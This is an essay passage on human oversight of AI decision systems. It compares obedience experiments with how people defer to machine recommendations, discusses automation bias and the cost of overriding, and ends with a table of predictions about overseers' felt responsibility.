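Under Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to stop it or override its output, and the organisation using the system must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). In the online version of the obedience experiment, by contrast, the subordinate's key for disobeying did not work.

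A second difference, that a machine can't punish anyone, matters less than it seems because Milgram's experimenter had no power to punish either, and even random orders lowered felt responsibility. Machines can evidently have some authority in a laboratory. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a robot gave the instructions to half of the 40 participants and a human gave them to the rest. According to Science in Poland, two people in each group refused to continue, so 90% obeyed in both. The groups were so small that the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points. Participants may also have been deferring to the university that had put the robot there. The results concern obedience and don't show how responsible participants felt.

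Larger studies suggest that machines exert less social pressure than people do, which makes both good and bad instructions easier to disregard. In four experiments with 1,701 people, *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* found that participants followed unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found the same for ethical recommendations. They attributed the difference to lower evaluation apprehension, meaning that people care less about looking bad in front of software.

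Overseers are also paid and trained for the job, unlike most people in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, so experiments with uninterested volunteers may exaggerate the problem. Employees may also resist a restriction. Faas, Bergs and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the outcome, so they don't seem to have stopped feeling responsible.

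Even so, an organisation can make a recommendation work much like an order. If the technician has seven seconds to decide and needs thirty to check the gauges, she can refuse but has no basis for it. If the software will act unless she objects, she approves by doing nothing, and she may feel that she only watched a mistake happen.

Penalties for overriding are probably the most important case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Many workplaces unintentionally make overriding harder, for example by requiring a written explanation for an override but not for an approval. If a manager also counts overrides and questions people who make many, those people again face a threat of punishment. The employer is then giving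 an instruction through the software, and a technician who says she was only following it may have a point.

Measuring the effect of advice will require different tools from those used in the obedience experiments. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that AI may affect people's experience of forming a decision, before they act on it. A technician who follows a recommendation could feel in full control of pressing the button and still doubt that the decision was hers. Asking her to judge the interval between the press and a tone would probably not detect that doubt. In a master's thesis, Edwards (2025) used both interval judgments and control ratings to study instructions from people and artificial agents, and reports that the experience of control was even weaker when a chatbot gave the instructions than when a person did. The study is a closer test of machine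 orders than of machine advice, because the participants were carrying out instructions.

### Predictions for a lone overseer

In the table, "directly tested" means that researchers have made the comparison with people and a machine, even if only in a laboratory or online. "Extrapolated" predictions are based on a result from a similar situation, and "speculative" ones are based only on argument.

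| Prediction | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer with one selectable option feels less responsible for a crash than one with several | Directly tested | No difference once both have seen the system fail equally often |
| People feel less responsible when the aid they can overrule is more accurate | Directly tested | Trained inspectors give the same ratings with good and mediocre aids |
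| People correct fewer AI mistakes when correcting takes more effort | Directly tested | Professional overseers correct as many either way |
| Adding useless options raises felt responsibility without preventing any crashes | Extrapolated from the final drone round | Ratings stay low once overseers learn that the options never help |
| Accountability for accuracy helps overseers catch more errors by current AI systems | Extrapolated from experiments with older aids | Accountable overseers miss as many errors as others |
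| Experts accept less wrong advice than lay people do when the task is part of their own job | Extrapolated from separate studies of each group | Both groups accept equally often in the same experiment |
| A deadline too short for checking lowers felt responsibility as much as removing the other options | Speculative | Ratings stay high under the deadline and fall only when options disappear |
| Overseers feel less responsible for an error that took effect by default than for one they actively approved | Speculative | Equal ratings after the same error |
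| Requiring reasons only for overrides lowers felt responsibility for the errors people approve | Speculative | Overrides become rarer but ratings do not change |
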